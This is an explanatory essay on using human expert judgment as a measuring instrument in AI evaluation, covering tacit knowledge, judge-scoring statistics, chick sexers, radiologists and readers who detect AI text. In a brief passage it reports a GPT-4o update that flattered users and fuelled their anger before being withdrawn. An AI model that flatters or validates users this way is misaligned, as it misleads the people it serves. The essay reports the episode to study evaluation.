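# Tacit human expertise as an instrument in AI evaluation

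## Human judgment as a measuring instrument

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, benchmark builders evaluate many models to rank them, and governments look for dangerous abilities. Some evaluations use a *formal metric*, a score computed by a fixed procedure, such as the share of tests that a model's code passes. Much of the rest depends on people. Physicians grade medical answers, software maintainers decide whether a model's code is fit to merge, red-teamers attack a model to find its failures, and readers say whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A *judge* is a person whose verdicts serve as measurements of an AI system, and an *automated grader* is a language model or program that does the grading instead.

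Good evaluators often cannot explain their judgments. They may think an answer is bad without being able to point to a rule, even though a benchmark score or a release decision depends on their verdict.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case in which the company relied on metrics over its experts' judgment. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, was ready for launch. Its scores on fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who talk with each new model before launch reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway, completing the rollout on April 25. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model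 was flattering users, validating their doubts and fueling their anger. No test in the release process had tracked sycophancy. The company called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block future launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

One launch in which the testers turned out to be right doesn't show that OpenAI should simply have trusted them. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often the same people felt uneasy about an update that proved harmless. If they complain about every update, their complaints in April carried no information. Whether to act on a tester's hunch depends on how often that tester has been right before, which an evaluator can measure.

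Better benchmarks have not removed the need for expert human judgment. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with nearly identical headline scores. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the two differed in usability, product fit and behavior over long tasks, and people found those differences by using the models.

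### What "tacit" means

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge." "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can keep her balance even if she has no idea how she does it, or an entirely wrong one.

Polanyi distinguished two ways of being aware of a thing. We can attend to it, which he called focal awareness, or rely on it while attending to something else, which he called subsidiary awareness. A man feeling his way with a stick relies on the jerks against his palm while attending to the object at the far end. Similarly, we recognize a face by relying on its features while attending to the person, and we could not list those features if asked. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even then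 the picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi (1966) argued in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that trained perception of this kind underlies all the descriptive sciences. He gave the example of medical students, who struggled for weeks before they could see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

The two kinds of awareness interfere with each other. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play. If the same holds for grading, making a judge work through a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, may change the verdict as well as explain it. But Polanyi also thought that analyzing an appearance into its parts deepens our understanding of it, provided we then look at the whole again.

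People who write or talk about tacit expertise tend to confuse three claims of very different strength: that experts do not state the rule they use, that they cannot state it, and that nobody could.

Sometimes experts could explain their judgments but have not yet done so. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers then interviewed them about specific past cases, using a structured method called cognitive task analysis, and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a different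 hospital and wrote a training program based on them. Some of what AI evaluators call taste may well be knowledge of this kind, which a good interview would bring out.

In other cases the expert cannot describe what they know, but somebody else can. Polanyi cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, yet when questioned they could not identify them. Polanyi counted this as tacit knowledge even though the experimenters, who had written the rule, could state it. He argued that even if a later study identifies the muscular acts involved in cycling, it will still be true that the cyclist knew how to perform them and could not tell what they were. He also allowed for knowledge that is "unspecifiable in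 a stronger sense", where the cues lie entirely below consciousness, as in an experiment whose subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

The claim that *nobody could* state the rule is much bolder. Polanyi wrote that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", and Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, defended a strong reading of him against management theorists who treat tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge awaiting translation. Tsoukas argues that people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do, not convert it into explicit knowledge. Just as someone has to match a map to the landscape by eye and with judgment, someone has to bridge the gap between the words of a written rule and the case at hand. Polanyi's own illustration was a formula for cycling that is no help to anyone learning to ride: to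 correct a given angle of imbalance, steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by that angle.

This is a good argument against replacing an apprenticeship with a manual. It matters less for evaluation, where nobody needs the rule to teach the skill. An evaluator needs only a procedure that reproduces the expert's verdicts, and a formula that is useless to the rider might do that. Contrary to Tsoukas, Kahneman and Klein held that the real cues a skilled judge relies on must be specifiable at least in principle, even if the judge does not know what they are.

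*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares what a model learns directly from people's verdicts with what stated criteria can recover. The criteria recover less, and the gap widens with more data as the amount they recover levels off. The gap is also larger where more people take part in the judgment. But no domain expert wrote a rubric for the study and nobody built a checker by hand, so the result applies only to criteria that an algorithm mined. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown the gap to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it.

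Evaluation requires only the middle claim. A *tacit judgment* is a verdict that a person can give reliably without being able to state the rule behind it. People who are guessing can't state a rule either, so calling a judgment tacit requires evidence that it is reliable.

### Trusting the eye or trusting the rule

Klein came to the subject by studying the commanders of firefighting companies. He found that most commanders under pressure considered one option at a time, rather than comparing two as his team had expected. They imagined carrying out the option, then used it, modified it or moved on to the next. They could do this because more than a decade of real and imagined fires had given them a store of patterns, much as a chess master is thought to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 positions. Klein's position, which is close to Polanyi's, is that trained perception is real and that the investigator's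 job is to learn from the people who have it.

The opposing tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reported in 1954 that simple statistical rules had predicted outcomes better than clinicians in almost every study he reviewed. Kahneman read Meehl's book a year later, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he had come to know each candidate and could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school indicated that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt confident in them. He later named this the illusion of validity. Psychologists in this tradition prefer to write the rule down and apply it the same way every time, and they give no weight to how sure the expert feels.

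Part of the disagreement was about who counts as an expert. Researchers on Klein's side usually defined an expert as someone whom colleagues regard as among the best. Researchers on Meehl's side compared the professional with the best formula that used the same information. A clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula, so both camps could be right about the same person. Recruiting a benchmark's graders by license or job title relies on the peer-based definition.

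Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for their disagreement and mostly failed to find it. They settled on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the judge can observe and how things turn out.
- The judge must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is quick and unequivocal.

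A nurse on a ward of sick infants meets both conditions. A stock trader does not meet the regularity condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Poker is regular enough to qualify even though its outcomes are uncertain, because good play reliably improves the odds. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments wicked. A more common problem is getting no feedback at all. A grader who marks thousands of chatbot answers but is never told which marks were right has very little opportunity to learn from that practice.

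Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar place by comparing tasks. He noticed that researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied fields like clinical psychology, where the subject is human behavior, while those who admired experts had mostly studied static fields like physics. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well in the evidence he gathered. Stockbrokers, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. The features that favor good performance, on his list, include:

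- stimuli that hold still, and decisions about things rather than behavior
- predictable problems that come up again and again
- available feedback and some means of objective analysis
- problems that break down into parts

AI output fits this list only partly. A page of text doesn't change while someone reads it, and graders see many pages. But the models change with every release, so cues that a judge learned on last year's models may no longer work. Much of what evaluators want to know also concerns behavior.

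Shanteau listed occupations whose experts perform well and occupations whose experts perform poorly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much less so with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise and thought it was typical of professionals. A physician's record of diagnosing patients is therefore evidence of skill at diagnosis, but not necessarily of skill at grading a chatbot's advice. The physician may not be able to tell whether the skill transfers, because a correct intuition feels the same as a faulty one. Confidence often depends on how coherent the information is, and weak, repetitive evidence can be coherent.

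Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, described a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions, and AI researchers have started to build on it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites the same conditions to explain when expert intuition is valid. It justifies structuring and calibrating expert knowledge by citing later work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which forecasters who combined judgment with structured methods and regular calibration beat both unstructured experts and purely statistical approaches. The conditions predict only where skill is likely to be found, not whether the particular person grading the answers has any.

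### Scoring the judge

An instrument can be checked even when nobody can inspect how it works. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) recommends a method for measurements that AI systems produce. Nobody can read a neural network's criteria off its parameters, so researchers should specify observable criteria of their own, compare the system's outputs with them and adjust for the systematic errors they find. The same reasoning applies to a person who cannot state the rule behind their judgments. The basic tool is the *known-answer item*, a piece of work whose correct verdict the evaluator has already established. The evaluator mixes enough of these, unmarked, into the judge's ordinary workload to build a record of the judge's accuracy.

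Three properties of that record matter, and they come apart in practice.

*Validity* is how closely a judge's verdicts track what they are meant to measure. (Kahneman and Klein used the word differently, for the regularity of an environment.) *Reliability* is how consistently the same work gets the same verdict from different judges, or from the same judge on different days. *Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Someone who claims to be 90% sure of each of 20 verdicts but gets only 13 right, or 65%, is badly overconfident. Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If half the answers in a set are bad, a judge who gives every answer a 50% chance of being bad is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the good answers from the bad ones.

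Poor reliability limits validity, since a judge who contradicts himself from one day to the next cannot be tracking anything closely. Kahneman and Klein considered such inconsistency a major weakness of informal judgment. However, high reliability does not guarantee validity. Suppose five of ten medical answers are short and correct, and the other five are long and fluent but contain a dangerous error. Two judges who both favor long, fluent answers pass the five dangerous ones and fail the five correct ones. They agree on all ten answers and are wrong every time. Without items whose correct answers are already known, a report on these judges would show perfect agreement and would not reveal their errors.

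For a judge who sorts work into two classes, known-answer items yield two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of true cases the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other cases the judge wrongly flags. A single measure of how well the judge separates the classes is *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 0.50 sits at 0, a share of 0.84 at about +1 and a share of 0.16 at about −1. If a judge reads 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, and flags 84 of the AI texts and 16 of the human ones, then d′ ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2. A judge who cannot tell the classes apart flags both equally often and scores 0.

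d′ is preferable to plain accuracy because it sets aside how readily a judge says yes. A more suspicious reader might flag 98 of the AI texts and 50 of the human ones. Her accuracy is 74% against the first judge's 84%, but her d′ is also about 2. She distinguishes the texts just as well but sets her threshold for flagging them too low, which brief instruction might fix. A judge with a low d′ needs to be trained or replaced. The formula assumes that the judge's impressions of each class follow normal curves of equal width. It gives no finite value when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, so analysts adjust such rates slightly before using it. OpenAI's testers had a hit to their credit in April 2025, but calculating their d′ would also require a false-alarm rate, and none was published.

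Agreement between judges needs a correction too, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. *Cohen's kappa* removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so kappas from sets with very different base rates are hard to compare. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 84. If each had passed answers at random at that rate, both would have passed an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would have failed it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge had passed half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have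 given a kappa of 0.68.

*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of judges, to judges who each saw only some of the work, and to graded scales, on which a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It compares the disagreement the judges show with the disagreement that chance would produce. Kappa and alpha both measure only reliability, so the two judges who failed every correct medical answer have a kappa of 1.

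### What to ask of any judge

The value of a human verdict on an AI system comes down to three questions.

The best check on a verdict is a fact that does not depend on the judge, such as a record of who wrote a text. A later outcome can also serve, if somebody waits for it. Other experts' opinions are easier to get, but they bring back the problem of the two judges who agreed. If the target is something like "a good answer", people have to decide what that means before they can check the verdict. Even then, as *The Measurement Revolution?* concedes, no validation can show that a measure captures such a concept perfectly.

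Having several judges grade the same work reduces random error but not the errors they share, so ten judges who all overrate long answers are hardly better than one. *Blinding*, which hides from the judge who or what produced the work, removes some shared error. *Standardisation*, which trains judges to a common scale, evens out differences in strictness but may teach everyone the same mistake. An evaluator can sometimes correct a total even when no individual verdict can be corrected. If the judge with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate flags 30% of a new batch of texts, the true share of AI texts is nearer (0.30 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16), or about 21%, provided the two rates still hold for that batch.

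A formal metric adds consistency, since a fixed procedure gives the same work the same score every time. Kahneman and Klein thought formal rules clearly outdo people in two opposite situations: where the cues are too weak for people to detect and use consistently, and where the environment is so regular that people err mainly through lapses of attention. But such a rule needs the right list of variables, a reliable criterion, a body of similar cases and stable conditions. OpenAI had many metrics for its April update but none for sycophancy. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process to measure a fault its testers had partly noticed.

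## Chick sexers and radiologists

Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, to avoid feeding birds that will never lay. The sexes look nearly identical at that age, and the people who sort them have become a standard example of experts who cannot explain their skill. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), expert sexers say they look at a chick's rear end and see a male or a female, often with no idea how they decide.

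Their verdicts are easy to check, though. If two sexers disagree, they can cut the bird open and examine its sex organs. The sexer squeezes the chick's vent open and looks for about half a second at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Trainees learn by sorting live birds, and an expert checks their work. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals, who estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their peak, sorting about a million birds a year. At their peak they averaged 99.4% at 960 birds an hour. These are the sexers' own figures, but hatcheries kept careful records because pay depended on them. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so anyone below about 97% accuracy would have owed the hatchery money.

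Some sexers avoided this feedback by calling every doubtful chick male, presumably because nobody would raise a chick labeled male and discover the mistake. Any judge whose rejections nobody rechecks can hide mistakes the same way, so known-answer items need to include work that should pass as well as work that should fail.

### A rule for sexing chicks

Biederman, a psychologist who studied vision, had tried on and off for almost 20 years to see the difference between the sexes in a published set of photographs. He and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the parts of each picture that mattered. They compared the circled areas and noticed that the male bead bulges outward, while the female bead is flat or curves inward. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so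 they had part of the rule in words, but none of them could remember seeing a simple diagram of it during training.

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience to sort 18 photographs, nine of each sex. About half of them then spent a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and how to judge its shape. They were to look for a round shape like a watermelon in males, and a flat shape or one like an upside-down pine tree in females. All 36 then sorted the pictures again in a new order, without feedback on their first attempt. The five professionals sorted the same pictures.

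| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Weighted by how common each type is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Accuracy fell from 59% to 54% among novices who did not get the sheet, so a second look at the pictures does not explain the improvement. Because similar scores could come from different methods, Biederman and Shiffrar also compared which pictures each group got wrong. The novices' accuracy from picture to picture correlated 0.21 with the professionals' before instruction and 0.82 afterwards. The correlation between two random halves of the professionals was 0.57. The sheet had apparently given the novices much of what the professionals used to judge the pictures.

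This is good evidence that an analyst can sometimes state a rule that experts apply without stating, but much weaker evidence that the novices had become as good as the experts. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals could not vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape, as they can with a live bird. In one photograph an inward curve looked like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. If errors fell evenly on the two sexes, the professionals' 72% accuracy on the photographs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, and the 99.4% they reported on the job to a d′ of about 5. Biederman and Shiffrar did not test the instructed novices on live chicks and thought it highly unlikely that they would match the professionals there.

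The rule also doesn't help when the bead's shape is unclear. The sexers had spent years learning rare types, and Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that they recognized these by matching them to remembered examples. A minute of reading could replace much of the expertise needed to sort the pictures, but perhaps not the last few percentage points of accuracy that hatcheries paid for.

### A glimpse of a mammogram

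A chick sexer can point to the bead, but radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, looks bad before they have found anything wrong in it. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested this impression. In one experiment, radiologists saw 120 images of single breasts for half a second each. They rated how abnormal each image seemed, then clicked on an outline of the breast where they thought the abnormality was. They distinguished abnormal breasts from normal ones with a d′ of 1.16, which for a judge with a neutral threshold means flagging about 72% of the abnormal images and 28% of the normal ones. Yet their clicks did not land on the abnormality significantly more often than chance.

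A third of the images showed the healthy breast of a woman who had signs of cancer in the other. These images contained no lesion, but the radiologists still distinguished them from normal ones with a d′ of 0.59.

Evans and colleagues tried to identify the cue. It did not depend on a mismatch between left and right, since radiologists could do the task with only one breast in view. Their ratings also barely correlated with breast density. Filtering out the coarse structure of the images hardly changed performance, but filtering out the fine detail made it much worse. The signal therefore seems to lie in the fine texture of the tissue, but this doesn't give a novice a simple description to look for, like the watermelon and the pine tree. A program may do better. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023) describes predicting these impressions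 from measurements of the whole image. People can also learn some of this skill from examples. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), 20 people without medical training learned to classify half-second views of tissue slides above chance after brief practice.

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, dispute the claim that radiologists can detect a mass without knowing where it is. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass. After a quarter of a second, readers who correctly reported a mass clicked inside it 35% of the time in fatty breasts, where a mass stands out, and 11% of the time in dense ones, compared with 4.4% expected by chance. Many of the misses were close, and in dense breasts lucky guesses could account for the correct reports from readers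 who couldn't locate the mass. But Carrigan and colleagues used only masses with a definite position, while Evans's group had also used tissue distortions with no clear edge. They acknowledge that their result does not explain how radiologists got a signal from the healthy breast.

However the signal works, it is weak compared with an ordinary reading, in which radiologists can look for as long as they like and reach a d′ of 2.5 to 3. It is also unsteady. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart, seeing each for half a second. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is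 perfect. The readers averaged 0.73 in one round and 0.72 in the other for telling cancers from normal images. Individual ratings were much less stable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median reader's agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.52, and agreement between different readers was 0.31.

When the researchers averaged the ratings of all 39 readers, agreement between the two rounds rose to 0.96. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, predicts a jump of about this size. If single judges agree at r, then for the average of k judges:

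reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If judges' ratings correlate with each other at 0.31 on average, the mean of their ratings has a reliability of 0.69 with five judges, 0.82 with ten and 0.95 with 39. Averaging can therefore give an evaluator a steady measurement from unsteady individual hunches, but it also preserves any error the judges share.

The impressions were useful for flagging suspicious images but not for ruling out cancer. A quarter of the images showed cancers, a quarter were normal, and the rest were earlier mammograms of women who later received a cancer diagnosis. Of the 20 images that a reader rated most suspicious, an average of 11 were cancers and two were normal. Of the 20 rated least suspicious, five were cancers and four were normal, roughly what a random draw would produce.

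### Asking for reasons

Asking judges to explain their first impressions might damage any information those impressions contain. More time alone seems harmless. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) reports that unlimited viewing neither hid the faint signal in radiologists' judgments nor strengthened it much. The worry about putting judgments into words goes back to a few well-known psychology experiments.

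*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a judgment often cannot observe how they made it and instead offer a plausible theory. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons that participants gave. One can object that the shoppers may have accurately reported that the far-right pair felt best, without knowing why it did, but their stated reasons still would not have helped anyone predict the choice.

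*Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990) found that describing a face in words could interfere with recognizing it. People watched a video of a bank robbery, then either wrote a description of the robber or did an unrelated task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with two different schedules. Writing the description straight after the video reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points, while writing it 20 minutes later, shortly before the lineup, reduced them by 16 points. The effect is real but smaller than first reported, and it depends heavily on timing. Because every lineup contained the robber, the laboratories measured how often people correctly picked him, but not how often they would pick someone when he was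 absent. Describing him may have made people worse at recognizing him, or only more reluctant to pick anyone.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had already ranked. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams, and 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on features that are easy to put into words, whether or not those features matter to them, and then adjust their preferences to match.

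None of these people was an expert at the task, so I don't expect the size of the effects to carry over to professional graders. The students lacked the practiced vocabulary for jam that the *Consumer Reports* tasters had, and they fell short of the standard set by the tasters' ranking. The lineup result concerns memory, whereas a grader usually has the answer on the screen. It applies more to a red-teamer who writes up a long conversation from memory and then rates it.

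The finding about stated reasons carries over more easily. A grader's explanation is a hypothesis about the verdict, and an evaluator can test it as Biederman and Shiffrar tested theirs, by giving the rule to people without the skill and checking whether they get the same items right and wrong as the grader. Guides to spotting AI text that draw on skilled readers' explanations can be tested the same way. It also makes sense to record a judge's overall verdict before asking for reasons or opening a rubric. Evaluators can then use items with known answers to check whether judges who must explain themselves do worse.

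### Five AI tools in one hospital

Radiologists also supply many of the answers that developers use to score medical AI. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months of fieldwork in the radiology department of a large US hospital, called Urbanside in the paper. The fieldwork followed 23 managers, most of whom still read scans, as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy but disappointed the managers in the hospital's own pilot study.

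| Tool and reported score | Developers' reference answers | Hospital's reference answers | Moved forward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age, 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists | Yes |
| Brain tumor outlines, 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Yes |
| Chest X-ray triage, 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Yes |
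| Mammograms, 0.93 | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound, 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing *know-what* from *know-how*. Know-what is knowledge that can be recorded, such as "malignant" or "ten years and four months". Know-how is what experts do to reach an answer they are willing to act on. A radiologist, for example, compares earlier images, considers the patient's history, orders another scan or asks a colleague. Developers train and score their tools on the recorded answers, so a high score means that a tool reproduces those answers, whether or not they are correct.

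The Bone Age tool is the clearest case. It estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray, and doctors use the estimate to manage growth disorders. A radiologist makes this estimate by finding the closest match in an atlas of reference images. Several atlases and methods exist, radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, and no further test can establish the true answer. The tool's score of 0.989 was for matching the developers' three radiologists to within 12 months.

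At Urbanside, the tool's estimates often did not match those of the two local radiologists. One manager wondered whether the hospital's standards were slightly different from those the tool had learned. If the local method made every hand look eight months older, for example, a tool that copied its developers perfectly would differ from the local readings by eight months for every child, even though neither group of radiologists had made a mistake by its own standard. The managers began to ask how consistent their own readings were and found that they did not know, with one saying, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

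The mammogram tool had a different problem. Its AUC was 0.11 higher than the radiologists', but the radiologists in the study had worked without the patients' earlier images, to keep the comparison with the tool even. In practice, radiologists consider it malpractice not to look at those images. Their score, much like the sexers' 72% on photographs, came from experts working without their usual evidence.

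The pilots may have gone poorly for reasons other than missing know-how. One manager complained that the brain tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it", which is wrong even if experts disagree about where a tumor ends. The managers pointed out that the tool's developers had used pristine research images, while the hospital's were messier. Differences between the hospitals' patients could also have mattered. Nobody had tested the Bone Age tool outside the hospital that developed it, and Lebovitz and colleagues do not compare the children at the two sites. They also do not publish the pilot scores, so the size of the shortfalls is hard to judge.

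Some of the hospital's reference answers may also have been wrong. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. If one radiologist's readings contain that many errors, a tool that is right about every patient will appear to be wrong 10% to 20% of the time. This matters most for the two breast tools, whose developers had used biopsies or follow-up while the hospital relied mostly on a single reader. A manager who reviewed the mammogram results found many cases where the tool was wrong and many where the radiologist was.

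The managers were more willing to go ahead with a tool where their own methods were poor. They kept exploring the Bone Age and brain tools partly because the field had no settled standard for either task, and the chest tool because it would only reorder the queue and leave the diagnosis to a radiologist.

A hospital could distinguish between some of these explanations by having its own radiologists and the developers' radiologists read the same X-rays from both sites. If the tool matches the developers' radiologists on all the images and only the hospital's radiologists differ, the two groups are using different standards. If the tool matches the developers' radiologists on the developers' images but not on the hospital's, the images or the patients are the more likely cause. For the breast tools, biopsies and long-term follow-up could show whether the tool or the radiologist was right, but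 there is no equivalent check for bone age.

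## Readers who recognise AI-written text

Researchers can score readers who think they can spot AI writing, because whoever generates a text knows where it came from. Most readers perform close to chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave nearly the same ratings to news texts by human writers and by six language models. Knowing the subject does not seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes studies in which coaches often could not tell a model's training plans from an expert's, and spine surgeons could not tell which application essays a model had written. In another study in the review, university lecturers recognized 57% of AI passages and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

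A few readers do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found five readers whose majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

### Finding the five

Half of the 300 articles were nonfiction pieces from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each, using the same title and subtitle and at about the same length. The readers judged the articles in five batches of 60, with 30 of each kind in random order. They did not see the titles, and nobody told them that the articles came in pairs, though an attentive reader might have noticed two pieces on the same story. Unlike interrogators in live conversation tests, they judged finished texts and could not ask questions.

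For each article, a reader highlighted telling passages, chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. The readers got no training and no feedback on which answers were wrong.

Russell and colleagues started with five freelancers of mixed backgrounds. Four had never used language models for writing and did little better than chance on the first batch of 60 articles. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, got 58 right. To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten who edited or wrote professionally and often worked with AI text, and tested them on five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 90%. Those four and the original top scorer became the "experts" for the remaining batches.

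Six of the ten recruits with the right background failed the screening. With only five hard articles, the test may have rejected some good readers, but using a chatbot for writing every week clearly doesn't guarantee skill. The screening also used articles from the first batch, so the experts' scores on that batch are probably slightly too high. But selection can't fully explain the scores, because someone guessing would get 54 of 60 right about once in 20 billion attempts, and the later batches used new articles.

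On the first batch, the experts flagged 92.7% of the AI articles on average and the non-experts flagged 56.7%. The paper's table and text give slightly different false-alarm rates: 4.0% and 3.3% for the experts, 51.7% and 52.5% for the non-experts. The experts' individual scores average 3.3%, so I use the figures from the text:

experts: d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.033) ≈ 1.45 + 1.84 ≈ 3.3

non-experts: d′ = z(0.567) − z(0.525) ≈ 0.17 − 0.06 ≈ 0.1

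The table's rates give 3.2 and 0.1, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

The readers' confidence barely reflected this gap. Non-experts rated theirs at 4.03 out of 5 on average, and experts at 4.39. The non-experts' explanations show that they relied on mistaken theories. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models do. The experts knew which words the models overused, and that people make more grammatical mistakes.

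Feedback can correct readers' mistaken ideas about what AI-written text looks like. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages about 100 words long, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which one the person wrote. Readers who learned the answer after each pair got 65.1% right, against 55.4% for readers who did not. Answers given with the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time without feedback, but were much more accurate with it.

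The five experts may have acquired their skill from labeled examples, which Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. People who edit AI text for a living get such examples because they usually know that a model wrote the text. Using AI often may not provide them, and among the Czech readers, how often people used AI did not predict accuracy in either group.

### Two readers with the same record

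The averages hide large differences between the experts. Each cell below gives a reader's hit rate and, in brackets, false-alarm rate, both in percent. The last two batches used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the final batch, the researchers instructed it to avoid detection.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
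| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| Annotator 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| Annotator 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Annotator 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Annotator 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
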